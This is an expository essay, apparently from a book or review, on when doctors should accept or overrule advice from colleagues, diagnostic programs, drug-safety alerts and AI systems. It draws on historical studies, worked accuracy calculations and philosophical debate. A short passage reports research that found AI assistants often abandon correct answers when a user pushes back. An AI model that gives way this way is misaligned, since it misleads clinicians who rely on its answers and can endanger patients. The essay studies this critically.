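
Kandemir and colleagues also found that patients treated as the conference advised lived a median of 79 months without their cancer returning, compared with 22 months for patients who were not. Only two of the 52 departures from the advice were known to be the doctor's choice, and patients who refuse chemotherapy may differ from those who accept it in ways the researchers could not adjust for. We therefore cannot conclude from this result that doctors harm patients by overruling conferences.

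### The right to disagree depends on rank

The doctors in these studies were mostly free to reject advice because it came from people who could not give them orders. Trainees had much less freedom in the surgical wards that the sociologist Charles Bosk described in *Forgive and Remember* (1979), based on 18 months of observing surgeons at an American teaching hospital. Senior surgeons generally forgave what Bosk called technical errors, such as a badly placed stitch, if the trainee reported them promptly and did not keep repeating them. They were much harsher about what he called normative errors, such as hiding a complication, because these suggested that the trainee could not be trusted.

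Bosk called another type of error quasi-normative. A trainee made this kind of error by departing from a senior surgeon's preferences, even if other good surgeons didn't share them. One surgeon might insist on a method of closing wounds that a colleague disliked, and a trainee moving between them would have to change methods to stay out of trouble. A trainee who argued from the research literature could still be at fault, because the senior surgeon took the departure as a sign of insubordination. Medical uncertainty therefore gave freedom to the surgeon in charge, but not necessarily to the doctor who had spent the most time with the patient. Freidson's account of Mary Goss's clinic, where juniors could reject a senior physician's advice if they could justify it, suggests that not every department worked this way. Bosk studied only one hospital, where trainees depended on their seniors for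 their careers.

Nurses had even less room to object. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling et al., 1966), an unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose, and hospital rules did not allow orders by telephone. Even so, 21 of the nurses went to give the drug, a harmless placebo, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to other nurses and to nursing students, nearly all said they would refuse.

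Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, got a very different result. They used Valium, which the nurses knew well, and let the nurses talk to colleagues as usual. Only two of 18 nurses were prepared to give the overdose. Knowing the drug and being able to ask somebody else probably both helped the nurses refuse, but Rank and Jacobson changed the two conditions together, so we cannot tell which mattered more. Nursing had also changed in the decade between the studies. Both experiments were small and involved orders, which are harder to reject than advice.

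More recent research finds that junior staff often speak up, but far from always. *Speaking Up about Traditional and Professionalism-Related Patient Safety Threats* (Martinez et al., 2017) surveyed trainee doctors at six American teaching hospitals. Of those who had recently seen a conventional safety problem, such as poor hand hygiene, 71% said they had spoken up, compared with 46% of those who had seen unprofessional behaviour. Fewer than half of the trainees answered the survey, and those who did may have overstated how often they spoke up. In England, about 71% of staff in the 2024 NHS Staff Survey said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only about 57% were confident that their employer would address them. Some hospitals now apply a similar hierarchy to software by requiring nurses to get a doctor's approval before overriding an algorithm.

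### A colleague and a machine as advisers

A treating physician can question a colleague. She can ask an infectious disease specialist what he thinks of a patient's swollen ankles, and his answer may expose a gap in his reasoning or in hers. She cannot question a risk score this way, but she can question a conversational AI system, a language model that answers in ordinary sentences, much as she would a colleague. She can tell it about the patient's missed tablets, ask for the best argument against her own diagnosis and get a reply within seconds.

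An AI system's reply to a doctor's objection may be less informative than a colleague's. A specialist who gives way has to admit that he was wrong, so his concession is some evidence that the doctor is right, whereas a language model may give way just because she pressed it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them. Newer systems may give way less easily, but a doctor who wins an argument with one should still check whether she gave it a new fact or only repeated her objection.

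A colleague can also examine the patient. A conversational AI can read the notes and ask the doctor to press the man's ankles, but it depends on her to do so and to report accurately what she finds. If she has already settled on heart failure, she may describe only the findings that fit that diagnosis. Many human advisers cannot examine the patient either. The psychiatrists who advised by eConsult did not see the patients, but primary care doctors acted on their advice in nearly every case. A doctor can reasonably take advice from someone who has not examined the patient, as long as she remembers what that person could not observe.

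Conversation is a poor substitute for a colleague's reputation. A specialist has reason to be careful, because the treating physician will stop asking for his advice if it is often poor. They will keep working together, so she also has reason to be polite, which may make her too slow to overrule him. She can dismiss an AI system's advice, rightly or wrongly, without offending anyone. The company that sells the system has a reputation to protect, but the system itself loses nothing by being wrong about a patient. However, a hospital can test the system on thousands of past cases, while few doctors know how often the cardiologist they rely on is right.

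Discussing a case with an AI system also doesn't let a doctor share the blame. The American code of 1847 divided blame equally among the doctors who had agreed on a treatment, and today a consultant who gave bad advice may have to explain himself to the patient, the hospital or a court. An AI system cannot lose a licence or pay compensation. If the man with heart failure turns out to have sepsis, the treating physician has to explain the error to his family herself, even if the software agreed with her.

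## How doctors treated computer advice before modern AI

Doctors accepted and rejected computer advice decades before language models existed. In the early 1970s, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. They did not want doctors to think it would take over their role, and compared it to a stethoscope, which helps doctors hear but leaves them free to disregard what they hear. Unlike a stethoscope, the program named a disease, so it could contradict the doctor.

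### A program for abdominal pain

A doctor filled in a form with the patient's symptoms and examination findings, and the program printed the probability of each of seven diagnoses. It used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability from new evidence. Among the Leeds patients, 28% had appendicitis and 49% had "non-specific" pain, for which nobody found a serious cause, so the odds of appendicitis against non-specific pain were 28 to 49. Suppose, using invented figures, that pain moves to the lower right side in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain. The odds for a patient with this symptom become 28 × 0.8 to 49 × 0.2, or about 22 to 10 in favour of appendicitis. The program repeated this step for every finding on the form. The method treats the findings as independent of each other within each disease, which is rarely quite true.

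De Dombal's group tested the program in 1971 on 304 emergency patients at one surgical unit. They gave it the findings of the registrar, a surgeon in training, and did not show its answers to the doctors treating the patients. The program's most probable diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, although he often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. If surgeons had followed the program in every case, they would have operated unnecessarily on six patients with non-specific pain and delayed no operation for appendicitis. They actually performed more than twenty unnecessary operations, and six patients with appendicitis waited over eight hours.

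These results were an early challenge to the stethoscope comparison, because a doctor who disregarded the program whenever it contradicted him would usually have been wrong. They were also consistent with the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 argument that statistical rules often predict at least as well as experts. However, the program could choose from only seven diagnoses, and it missed all eight patients who had something else, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. It also needed a doctor to examine the patient, and in two cases it gave no answer because the doctors disagreed about what they had found.

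Doctors may have gained from the program without following its advice. De Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks later reported that the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4% during the trial, then rose again after the trial ended in August 1972. They suggested that regular feedback and the discipline of recording findings had helped the doctors. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reported a much larger study, covering 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight centres. The accuracy of the doctors' first diagnoses rose from about 46% to 65% after the program was introduced. But the study compared two periods, and the program came with new forms and feedback, so again we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from its advice.

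The Leeds group also tested whether doctors' own knowledge could replace the program's records. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) describes running the program on 472 patients, once with data from 600 earlier patients and once with six clinicians' estimates of how often each symptom occurs in each disease. The program was more accurate with the real data, which suggests that doctors were better at finding signs than at remembering how common they were.

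### MYCIN and the demand for reasons

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its opening screen, reproduced in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, described it as a program "designed to advise you". Unlike the Leeds program, it used if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) gives an example: if bacteria are round, grow in clumps and take up a particular stain, there is evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that they are *Staphylococcus*. A doctor who asked MYCIN for its reasons would see the rule in English and could object to a specific step, for example, if she knew the laboratory had prepared the stain badly.

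*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), the best-known evaluation of MYCIN, compared prescriptions for ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions: the treatment the patient had actually received, one from MYCIN, and one each from seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer was involved. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty and 30% for the student.

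The result showed that a program could perform about as well as specialists, but it is weak evidence that MYCIN was better. The best-rated specialist trailed it by only two ratings out of 80. The evaluators also disagreed with each other. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, as four of them would have done, while the other four wanted a second antibiotic and rejected the prescription. Half the evaluators would therefore have agreed with a doctor who overruled MYCIN in that case. Yu and colleagues did not test whether doctors would accept the advice or whether patients would do better, and MYCIN never entered routine hospital use.

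In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians what they would want from a computer consultant. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 to +2. They rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42. They rated never making an error in diagnosis (−0.45) or treatment (−0.25) much lower. They objected most strongly to the system becoming the standard for acceptable practice (−0.80). They were more willing to accept programs that helped them than programs that took over their work.

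Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. Their evidence did not fully support this, because they had asked about hypothetical systems and had not watched anyone use one. All the physicians either had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing or had links to Stanford's medical school, and only 41% of those contacted outside the course replied. Physicians who had never used such a program may also have asked for explanations without considering how long they would take to read.

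Still, the survey gave reason to prefer systems like MYCIN to statistical programs. MYCIN's rules resembled something a colleague might say, unlike a probability calculated from 600 patients. Explanations also help a doctor who has the final say find out where she and the program disagree. According to Rennels and Miller, however, MYCIN's researchers concluded that they could not produce adequate explanations from its existing rules, because a rule can be correct without containing the medical reasons behind it. Teach and Shortliffe also wanted explanations to be "persuasive", which would help a doctor accept good advice but could make her less likely to overrule bad advice.

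### From verdicts to critiques

Perry Miller, an anaesthetist at Yale and the co-author of the 1988 article, thought that programs should wait for the doctor's plan before advising. In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), he objected that systems which imitate a doctor's decision-making end up trying to tell doctors how to practise. His ATTENDING program instead criticised a plan the anaesthetist had already made. The anaesthetist used menus to describe the patient, the operation and the proposed anaesthetic. ATTENDING stored the possible anaesthetics as a network of choices, with a list of risks for each, and traced the doctor's plan as a path through it. It then looked for paths with fewer risks and wrote a few paragraphs comparing them with the plan.

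In Rennels and Miller's example, an anaesthetist plans to use thiopental to put a man to sleep who has severe asthma and may also have lost fluid. The computer program ATTENDING flags that thiopental might tighten his airways and lower his blood pressure. It suggests ketamine, which tends to relax the airways and support blood pressure, but the choice remains with the anaesthetist.

In the sepsis case, the treating physician plans to withhold antibiotics until ten o'clock while she waits for tests. A program that gave a verdict might print "Probable sepsis. Start antibiotics now." A program that critiqued her plan might give the same advice this way: "Heart failure and the missed tablets explain the breathlessness and swollen ankles, but infection better explains the raised white cells. Waiting until ten could harm him if he has sepsis, while a first dose of antibiotics carries a small risk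 if he does not. Consider giving it now and stopping if the tests point to his heart alone."

Both programs recommend antibiotics now, but the critique gives her reasons she can respond to. She might reply that any acute illness can raise the white cell count, or accept the point about delay and reassess him at eight instead. The verdict leaves her only to comply or refuse. But the critique takes longer to read, and its measured tone could make an urgent warning sound optional. If the man's blood pressure suddenly fell, she would be better off with the verdict.

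Critiquing has other limits. A program that starts from the doctor's plan may take her mistakes as given, and it has nothing to criticise until she has made one. Miller's later system for patients on ventilators, VQ-ATTENDING, worked out the goals of treatment before criticising the settings, but it was unclear what it should do if the doctor had a different goal. Doctors also had to spend time typing in their plans. Johan van der Lei's HyperCritic, a Dutch system, avoided this by taking the doctor's actions from computerised medical records.

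### The attack on the "Greek Oracle"

The most quoted criticism of computer verdicts came from Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who had both worked on a program that gave them. Miller (not the Miller who designed ATTENDING) had helped to build the program, INTERNIST-1, at the University of Pittsburgh. It covered much of general internal medicine. *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) argued that an over-ambitious model of computer diagnosis had helped to keep such systems out of general use. In that model, the doctor brings a case to the machine as if to an oracle and waits passively for the answer.

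The argument was partly practical. Randolph Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a full consultation took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, enter them and wait. The team also came to realise that most doctors facing a difficult case need help with only part of it, such as which diseases could explain an odd pair of findings or which test to order next.

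The developers of INTERNIST-1 turned its store of knowledge into a set of tools called Quick Medical Reference, or QMR. A doctor who entered a fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count would get a ranked list of 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart valves at the top. She could also propose a diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings that diagnosis explained, the expected findings that were missing, and what to check next. The doctor controlled the questions and made the final decision.

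Modern software has partly resolved the practical objection. TREWS, for example, takes its data from the hospital record, so nobody has to spend an hour typing. The objection to making the doctor passive still applies, but there is little evidence that giving doctors more control was enough to make them use these programs. Rennels and Miller described ATTENDING and similar systems as research prototypes. Four years after the criticism of the oracle model, Randolph Miller accepted in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (1994) that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, though he noted that simpler diagnostic tools had become common.

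### Drug-safety alerts

Most doctors eventually met computer advice in the form of drug-safety alerts. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function, and displays a warning about any possible problem. An alert, like a critique, responds to something the doctor already plans to do. But it usually interrupts her work with a general warning, unlike ATTENDING's paragraphs, and she has to cancel the order or override the alert.

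Doctors override most of these alerts. The best-known review, by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues in 2006, found override rates between 49% and 96%, as *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* reports. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) counted 7,098 drug interaction warnings among 92,272 hospital orders and found that doctors overrode 92% of the warnings. It also cites other recent studies with rates of 91%, 94% and 96%.

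These rates do not show how often the doctors were wrong, so researchers ask reviewers, often pharmacists or physicians, to read the patient's record and judge whether each override was appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. The share depends a lot on the type of alert. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, reported that 53% of overrides were appropriate overall, but 92% were for allergy warnings and only 12% for warnings about kidney function.

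### What a high override rate can mean

Suppose the man with heart failure takes an ACE inhibitor, a common heart drug, and his doctor adds spironolactone. The software warns that the two together can raise potassium to a dangerous level. The warning is true, but doctors often combine these drugs because both can help in heart failure. If his doctor checks his kidney function, chooses a low dose and orders a blood test for the following week, overriding the alert is sound judgment. If she clicks through without reading it and orders no test, the override is unsafe. The hospital's override rate counts both decisions as overrides, without distinguishing between them.

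The alert itself may be poor. A warning that appears for every patient on a common drug combination, whatever their test results, will be irrelevant to most of them, and it tells a doctor nothing new if she has already considered the risk. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* lists irrelevance, inadequate content and repetition among the reasons doctors override alerts or seldom accept them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* adds that the success of such software can depend on how closely its advice matches what the doctor intends and how much control she has over her response.

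Poor alerts can also make doctors miss good ones. Van der Sijs describes alert fatigue as a mental state in which alerts have taken up so much time and energy that doctors may wrongly override relevant warnings along with irrelevant ones. Fatigue should ease when there are fewer alerts, but a doctor who has learned to click "override" before reading may keep doing it. Making alerts harder to override is not a reliable cure either. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, studied a Japanese hospital where doctors entered a password to override an alert. A password slows doctors down but does not show whether they thought about the warning.

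Even the share of appropriate overrides can be misleading. If ten of 100 alerts deserve action, a careful doctor overrides the other 90, and all her overrides are appropriate. A careless doctor who overrides 90 at random has the same override rate. On average, he dismisses nine of the ten important alerts, yet 81 of his 90 overrides, or 90%, are appropriate. Reviewers therefore need to judge the alerts that doctors accepted as well as those they overrode, and report what share of the important ones led to action.

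A hospital can often use its existing records to separate these explanations further. If nearly every doctor overrides the same alert and reviewers agree with them, the hospital should change the alert. If doctors override important warnings more often late in a shift or after a long run of alerts, fatigue is a likely cause. If one doctor dismisses every kind of warning within a second, whatever the workload, habit looks more likely, though she may recognise a familiar alert. If doctors give "will monitor" as their reason, the hospital can check whether they ordered the blood test.

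Patients' outcomes are another way to check whether overrides were appropriate. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, examined 2,448 overridden alerts, and reviewers judged about 82% of the overrides appropriate. There were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries for every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 for every 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers could therefore identify the more dangerous overrides fairly well, although judging whether an override could have caused injury is partly the same as judging whether it was appropriate.

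Hospitals can also make an alert very hard to override, but this can delay treatment that patients need. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of such an alert. It warned clinicians against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for treatment they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic.

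## When a doctor is justified in overruling a more accurate adviser

The Leeds abdominal pain program was usually right when it contradicted a surgeon, but not always. A doctor with such an adviser needs a way to tell when to prefer her own judgment. Paul Meehl concluded in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, that such occasions exist but are rare.

### Meehl and the broken leg

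Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in their head. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines it, for example by adding points for each risk factor. Both methods can use the same information, and an expert may have collected it, as doctors did for the Leeds program. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) credits Meehl with making the choice between these methods a central question in applied psychology. About 20 studies had compared them by 1954, and they strongly favoured statistical prediction.

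In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema this evening, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should expect him to stay at home, however good the formula's record, because the formula did not account for the broken leg. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* explains that this fact is decisive because it is objective, the observer can establish it with high accuracy, and it is closely linked to staying at home. Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have such clear facts, so they can rarely, if ever, disregard a valid formula.

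Later research mostly supported Meehl. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl cites William Grove and colleagues' (2000) meta-analysis of 136 studies. No more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician. The formulas' advantage averaged only about 10%, and in many studies the two methods did about equally well. These comparisons also suit formulas because they involve questions with a few possible answers, machine-readable data, and a score based on average accuracy. They are weaker evidence about decisions where people disagree over what counts as a good result.

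If "broken legs", the facts that justify departing from a formula, are rare, people should seldom depart from it, but they tend to see too many exceptions. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole decisions in Pennsylvania. A parole board member might learn that one prisoner has a job waiting and another writes to his daughter every week. Either fact can look like a broken leg, but nobody can know whether it is one without counting how many prisoners like these reoffend. The board also never finds out how the prisoners it refused would have behaved if released, so it may not discover its mistakes. In an earlier article in *Science* (1989), the same three psychologists concluded that clinicians who are free to correct statistical predictions make more wrong corrections than right ones.

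Overconfidence adds to the problem. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people who worked with an algorithm's predictions about who was lying made its performance worse or failed to improve it, partly because they overestimated how well humans detect lies. Doctors may behave differently, though, because accusing someone of lying has social consequences that diagnosing an infection does not.

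In the sepsis case, the missed water tablets are only partly like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The software had no information about them, and missing them makes heart failure more likely. But the patient could still have an infection, whereas a broken leg almost certainly keeps a man from going to the cinema. A call from the laboratory saying that the patient's blood results belong to someone else would be much closer to Meehl's example. If the software has a good record with similar patients and still recommends antibiotics once the missed tablets are entered, the tablets are a weaker reason to disagree.

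### A hundred patients

A calculation shows how often the doctor has to be right to justify overruling a more accurate adviser. Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis, correctly in 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor does so in 80. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is as likely to be wrong about the patients the AI gets right as about those it gets wrong.

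The AI and the doctor are both right in 72 patients (90% of 80) and both wrong in two (10% of 20). Because there are only two possible answers, they agree in all 74. They disagree in the other 26, where the AI is right in 18 and the doctor in eight.

If the doctor always overrules the AI when they disagree, she makes 72 + 8 = 80 correct decisions, the same as she would without the AI. If she never overrules it, she makes 72 + 18 = 90. Suppose she overrules it in ten of the 26 disagreements and is right in six. She gains six correct decisions and loses four, which raises the total from 90 to 92. The doctor and the AI together do better than either alone, even though the doctor is less accurate than the AI.

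In general, if she overrules the AI *k* times and is right *r* times, she gains *r* correct decisions and loses *k* − *r*. Her total is 90 + *r* − (*k* − *r*), or 90 + 2*r* − *k*, which is more than 90 only if *r* is more than half of *k*. If all errors are equally serious, overruling therefore helps only when she is right more than half the times she does it. A more accurate AI doesn't change this rule, but makes it harder to satisfy. According to the 1989 article, clinicians made more wrong corrections than right ones, so they were failing this test.

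The doctor cannot pass it by choosing her ten cases at random. She is right in only eight of the 26 disagreements, or 31%, so ten random overrulings would include about three correct ones and reduce her total to about 86. She needs evidence that raises her chance of being right from 31% to over 50%. Bayes' theorem, which the Leeds program also used, shows how strong this evidence must be. Her odds of being right start at 8 to 18, so the evidence must be more than 18/8, or 2.25, times as common in disagreements where she is right as in those where the AI is right. Her confidence does not justify overruling the AI if she feels sure just as often when she is wrong.

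A doctor can be less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate for a particular kind of patient. Suppose the AI is right in only 60% of patients with severe heart failure, because its developers had few such patients to train it on, while the doctor is right in 80%. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 44 of every 100 such patients, and the doctor is right about 32 of those 44, or 73%. She has good reason to overrule the AI whenever they disagree about such a patient. But she needs test results for this group, because a few memorable failures would not establish that the AI is right only 60% of the time.

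### Unequal costs and shared errors

A missed case and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Suppose missing a case of sepsis does nine times as much harm as giving antibiotics to someone who does not need them. A doctor who overrules a sepsis warning prevents one unit of harm if she is right and causes nine if she is wrong, so she breaks even if she is right 90% of the time. If the AI finds no sepsis and she treats the patient anyway, the harms are reversed, and she breaks even at 10%. In general, if a missed case does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, she should overrule a warning only if her chance of being right is more than *M*/(*M* + *F*), and an all-clear only if it is more than *F*/(*M* + *F*).

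The ten overrulings that improved the doctor's accuracy could therefore help or harm her patients. If she overruled ten warnings, she would spare six patients unnecessary antibiotics but miss four cases of sepsis, a net loss of 30 units. If she overruled ten all-clears, she would catch six cases and treat four people needlessly, a net gain of 50.

A warning can deserve action even when it is probably wrong. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, so if their evaluations were correct, a doctor who dismissed one of these alerts at random would have been right 62% of the time. That is much too low when a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, because the doctor then needs to be 90% sure that the alert is wrong. In the sepsis case, the physician can lower that standard by promising to reassess the man at ten o'clock. If finding a mistake early reduces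 its harm from nine units to three, she needs to be only 75% sure.

Doctors and AI systems also make some of the same errors. A system that learned from doctors' diagnoses may have learned their mistakes, and a misleading blood result can lead both to the wrong diagnosis. Throughout the table, the AI is right about 90 patients and the doctor about 80, but the number of patients they both get wrong varies.

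| Both wrong | They disagree | Doctor right when they disagree | Most correct decisions possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 8 | 98 |
| 6 | 18 | 4 | 94 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

The last column gives the result if the doctor overrules the AI only when she is right. The more errors they share, the less she can improve on the AI's accuracy. In the bottom row, she is wrong in every case where the AI is wrong, so she makes a mistake whenever she overrules it. A hospital that wants doctors to catch an AI's errors therefore needs doctors who notice different things from the AI, and that may matter more than a small improvement in the doctors' overall accuracy.

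*When the Algorithm Speaks First* gives some reason to expect differences. It describes a clinician's errors as idiosyncratic and a model's errors as affecting whole groups of patients at every institution that uses it. A doctor who knows which groups the model fails can use that knowledge, as in the heart failure example. If nobody has identified the group, the same mistake can continue at many hospitals.

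### Disagreeing with a system that gives no reasons

These calculations require knowing how accurate the doctor and the AI are. Philosophers have paid more attention to doctors who do not know this and cannot question the AI. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020) imagined a doctor who diagnoses one skin disease while an algorithm diagnoses another with similar confidence.

Grote and Berens start from the premise that the doctor and the algorithm are both experts of a sort. The doctor cannot learn why the algorithm disagrees, because its calculations are too complex for anyone to follow. Comparing confidence scores does not help, since such algorithms are often overconfident and a person who feels 80% sure may not mean what an algorithm's 80% score means. Theories about disagreement between equals also conflict, because she should become less sure of her diagnosis on the "equal weight" view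 but may keep it on the "steadfast" view. She therefore has no secure basis for choosing. Grote and Berens worry that she will defer to the algorithm to protect herself from blame, whether or not that is best for the patient.

Grote and Berens called deferring to the algorithm a reasonable choice, especially for novices, because the algorithm had probably learned from several experts. But they also thought that deference lacked proper support as long as nobody could assess the algorithm's reliability. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) overstates their position by presenting them as supporters of deference.

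Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch (2021) went further. Assuming that the AI is the better judge, they concluded that a doctor who respects the evidence will adopt its verdict, even though this conflicts with patient-centred medicine. As Pozzi and colleagues point out, Bjerring and Busch let a doctor's practical know-how excuse a departure from the AI's advice but not justify it. The 100-patient example shows that this is too strict. A doctor who is right in six of ten overrulings needs no excuse, because she makes the combined result more accurate.

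Alex London responds to the worry about opacity by arguing that good testing matters more than explanation. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports that he, like Funer and Wiesing, compares opaque systems to poorly understood treatments, and that he thinks patients suffer when people value explanations above careful testing. His critics answer that a system that has learned correlations without causes can be dangerous, and that patients may lose trust in doctors who use it. Cynthia Rudin argues that an interpretable model could in principle replace any opaque one. London objects that interpretable models often take far longer to train.

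London is right that the doctor has a reason to start from the AI's answer, even if she can't explain it, when tests show that the AI is right in 18 of 26 disagreements with doctors. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* says that performance across a test population implies nothing about an individual patient, but by that reasoning it would also be pointless to ask how often a surgeon's operations succeed. An explanation is more useful for finding exceptions, where the doctor should not rely on the AI's answer. If she knows that the sepsis warning depended mainly on a raised lactate, she can check whether something other than sepsis raised it.

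### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a different way out. Their argument has four steps:

1. A doctor who disagrees with an equally qualified colleague has to justify her decision, because she is responsible for it.
2. She can do so by exchanging reasons with the colleague until one of them changes their mind or they see what further evidence they need.
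3. An AI cannot take part in this exchange. Tools that highlight the features behind its answer let the doctor read reasons into it, but they do not give her the AI's own reasons.
4. She therefore cannot responsibly settle the disagreement by herself, whichever side she takes.

From this they derive a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must get a second opinion from another physician if an AI's diagnosis contradicts hers. If the AI agrees, she need do nothing more. They compare the AI to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with her and dies before anyone can discuss his opinion with him. They think she could not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. The comparison supports them less than it seems to, because if the colleague had been right much more often than she was, ignoring his diagnosis would also be hard to defend,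 and she could take responsibility for following it.

The rule does fairly well in the 100-patient example. Suppose the second doctor is also right 80% of the time, makes independent errors and has the deciding vote. He settles about 21 of the 26 disagreements correctly, which brings the total to about 93, better than the AI alone. But 26 of every 100 patients need a second doctor, and he improves on the AI only if he is right about more than 18 of them. If he trained with the first doctor and shares many of her mistakes, he might be right about only 17, and the hospital would do better to follow the AI.

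Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that their rule gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive. They also limit it to places with enough doctors, because where doctors are scarce, the need for care may outweigh concerns about responsibility. Pozzi and colleagues add that some patients cannot wait for a second opinion, and that the second doctor may suggest a third course of action. The second doctor can discuss the reasons for this suggestion with the first doctor but not with the AI, so the original disagreement remains.

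Another objection is that the rule requires no justification when the doctor and the AI agree. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, challenge treating agreement and disagreement differently, since a doctor and an AI can agree and both be wrong. In the 100-patient example, both are wrong in two of 74 agreements. If they share six errors, both are wrong in six of 82, and the rule would catch none of them. Still, about 97% of agreements are right when errors are independent, so a hospital with few spare doctors should use them mainly to review disagreements. It could also check a random sample of agreements to find out whether shared errors are common.

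Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, give the doctor more freedom and do not require a second opinion. They distinguish three causes of conflict, using breast cancer as an example. The doctor may have made a mistake, such as copying a patient's previous treatment wrongly. The system may have malfunctioned, for example by misreading an image and reporting late-stage cancer in a patient who has no symptoms. Or both conclusions may be defensible, as when the doctor sees no cancer and the system reports an early one. They call this last conflict a meaningful disagreement, provided that the doctor can understand how the system might have reached its result. She may then overrule the system and has a "prerogative to be wrong", but she must have reasons.

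Given this distinction, the doctor can sensibly check her own information first, then the system's, and only then treat the conflict as a difference of judgment. However, she often cannot tell at the time which kind of conflict she has, because a malfunction that produces a plausible answer looks just like a meaningful disagreement. The prerogative to be wrong also determines who may decide, but not how often she should use it. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* likewise finds it unclear how much weight an algorithm's suggestion carries in a disagreement, and reports a proposal to train physicians to manage such conflicts. That training could include tracking how often their overrulings turn out to be right.

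### Disagreements about facts and about values

The disagreements so far have been about questions with a right answer. Pozzi and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a 75-year-old patient has a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A hypothetical AI system, described as well tested, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor, Dr. Parker, agrees that there is a clot but prefers to give no drug and watch the patient closely.

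Pozzi and colleagues trace such disagreements to three sources. The doctor and the AI may have different evidence, since Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable and hear about earlier trouble with blood thinners. They may give different weight to the same evidence, such as an old bleed. Or they may differ in which outcome they put first, with the AI's advice giving priority to preventing another clot and the doctor's to preventing a bleed. Pozzi and colleagues therefore reject a single procedure for all disagreements, and suggest that Dr. Parker might use the AI's advice to reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners.

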